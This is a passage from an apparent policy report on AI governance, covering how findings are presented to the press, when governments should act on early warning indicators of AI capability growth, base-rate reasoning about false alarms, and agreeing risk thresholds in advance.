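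Ministers should agree in writing, before the findings exist, that their press releases will carry the main findings in the authors' words. Developers can accept a similar term in their access agreements, along with a ban on advertising a test result as government approval. The authors can't bind the press, but they can publish a reply to any serious misquotation within two working days. They have to reply to both exaggeration and dismissal, whether from a newspaper or their own minister, because a body that corrects only its critics will soon look like a press office.

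### Acting before the evidence is clear

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that governments face an evidence dilemma: if they wait for firm proof before making rules for AI, they may miss the chance to prevent harm. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. But a government that reacts to every early sign will spend money on threats that never arrive, and may lock in rules that suit older models.

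An indicator has to trigger early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government needs 18 months to prepare for AI that can complete month-long software projects half the time. If the length of tasks AI can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times in 18 months, so the indicator has to trigger at 1/32 of a working month, or about 5 hours. If it doubles every 6.6 months, the indicator has to trigger at about 25 hours. Astra has passed both thresholds. A government that wanted 18 months' notice would already have had to start preparing, without proof that the trend will continue.

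Early alarms are often false, however. Say there is a 10% chance that a serious danger will arrive within two years, and an early sign appears in 80% of the cases where it does and 30% of those where it doesn't. After the sign appears, the chance is 23% (0.08/0.35), so about three in four such alarms are false. The rule for the Secretary's secure site applies here too. If being caught unprepared would be five times as bad as preparing needlessly, the cut-off is about 17%, and even this weak sign justifies starting to prepare. If the two would be equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and the government should wait for better evidence. The lower cut-off will often be enough for training staff or drafting an emergency law, while an expensive measure that is hard to reverse may need to meet the higher one.

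Agreeing on thresholds beforehand makes such decisions faster and less political. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) came out of a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government agreed on two thresholds for automated AI research, with measurable indicators and four recommendations. The group was too small to represent everyone, but it showed that people from different sectors can agree on thresholds before anyone knows which company will reach them first.

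Ministers and legislators should choose what happens at each threshold, because they are accountable for the consequences. The report's writers should say only whether AI has reached a threshold and how sure they are.
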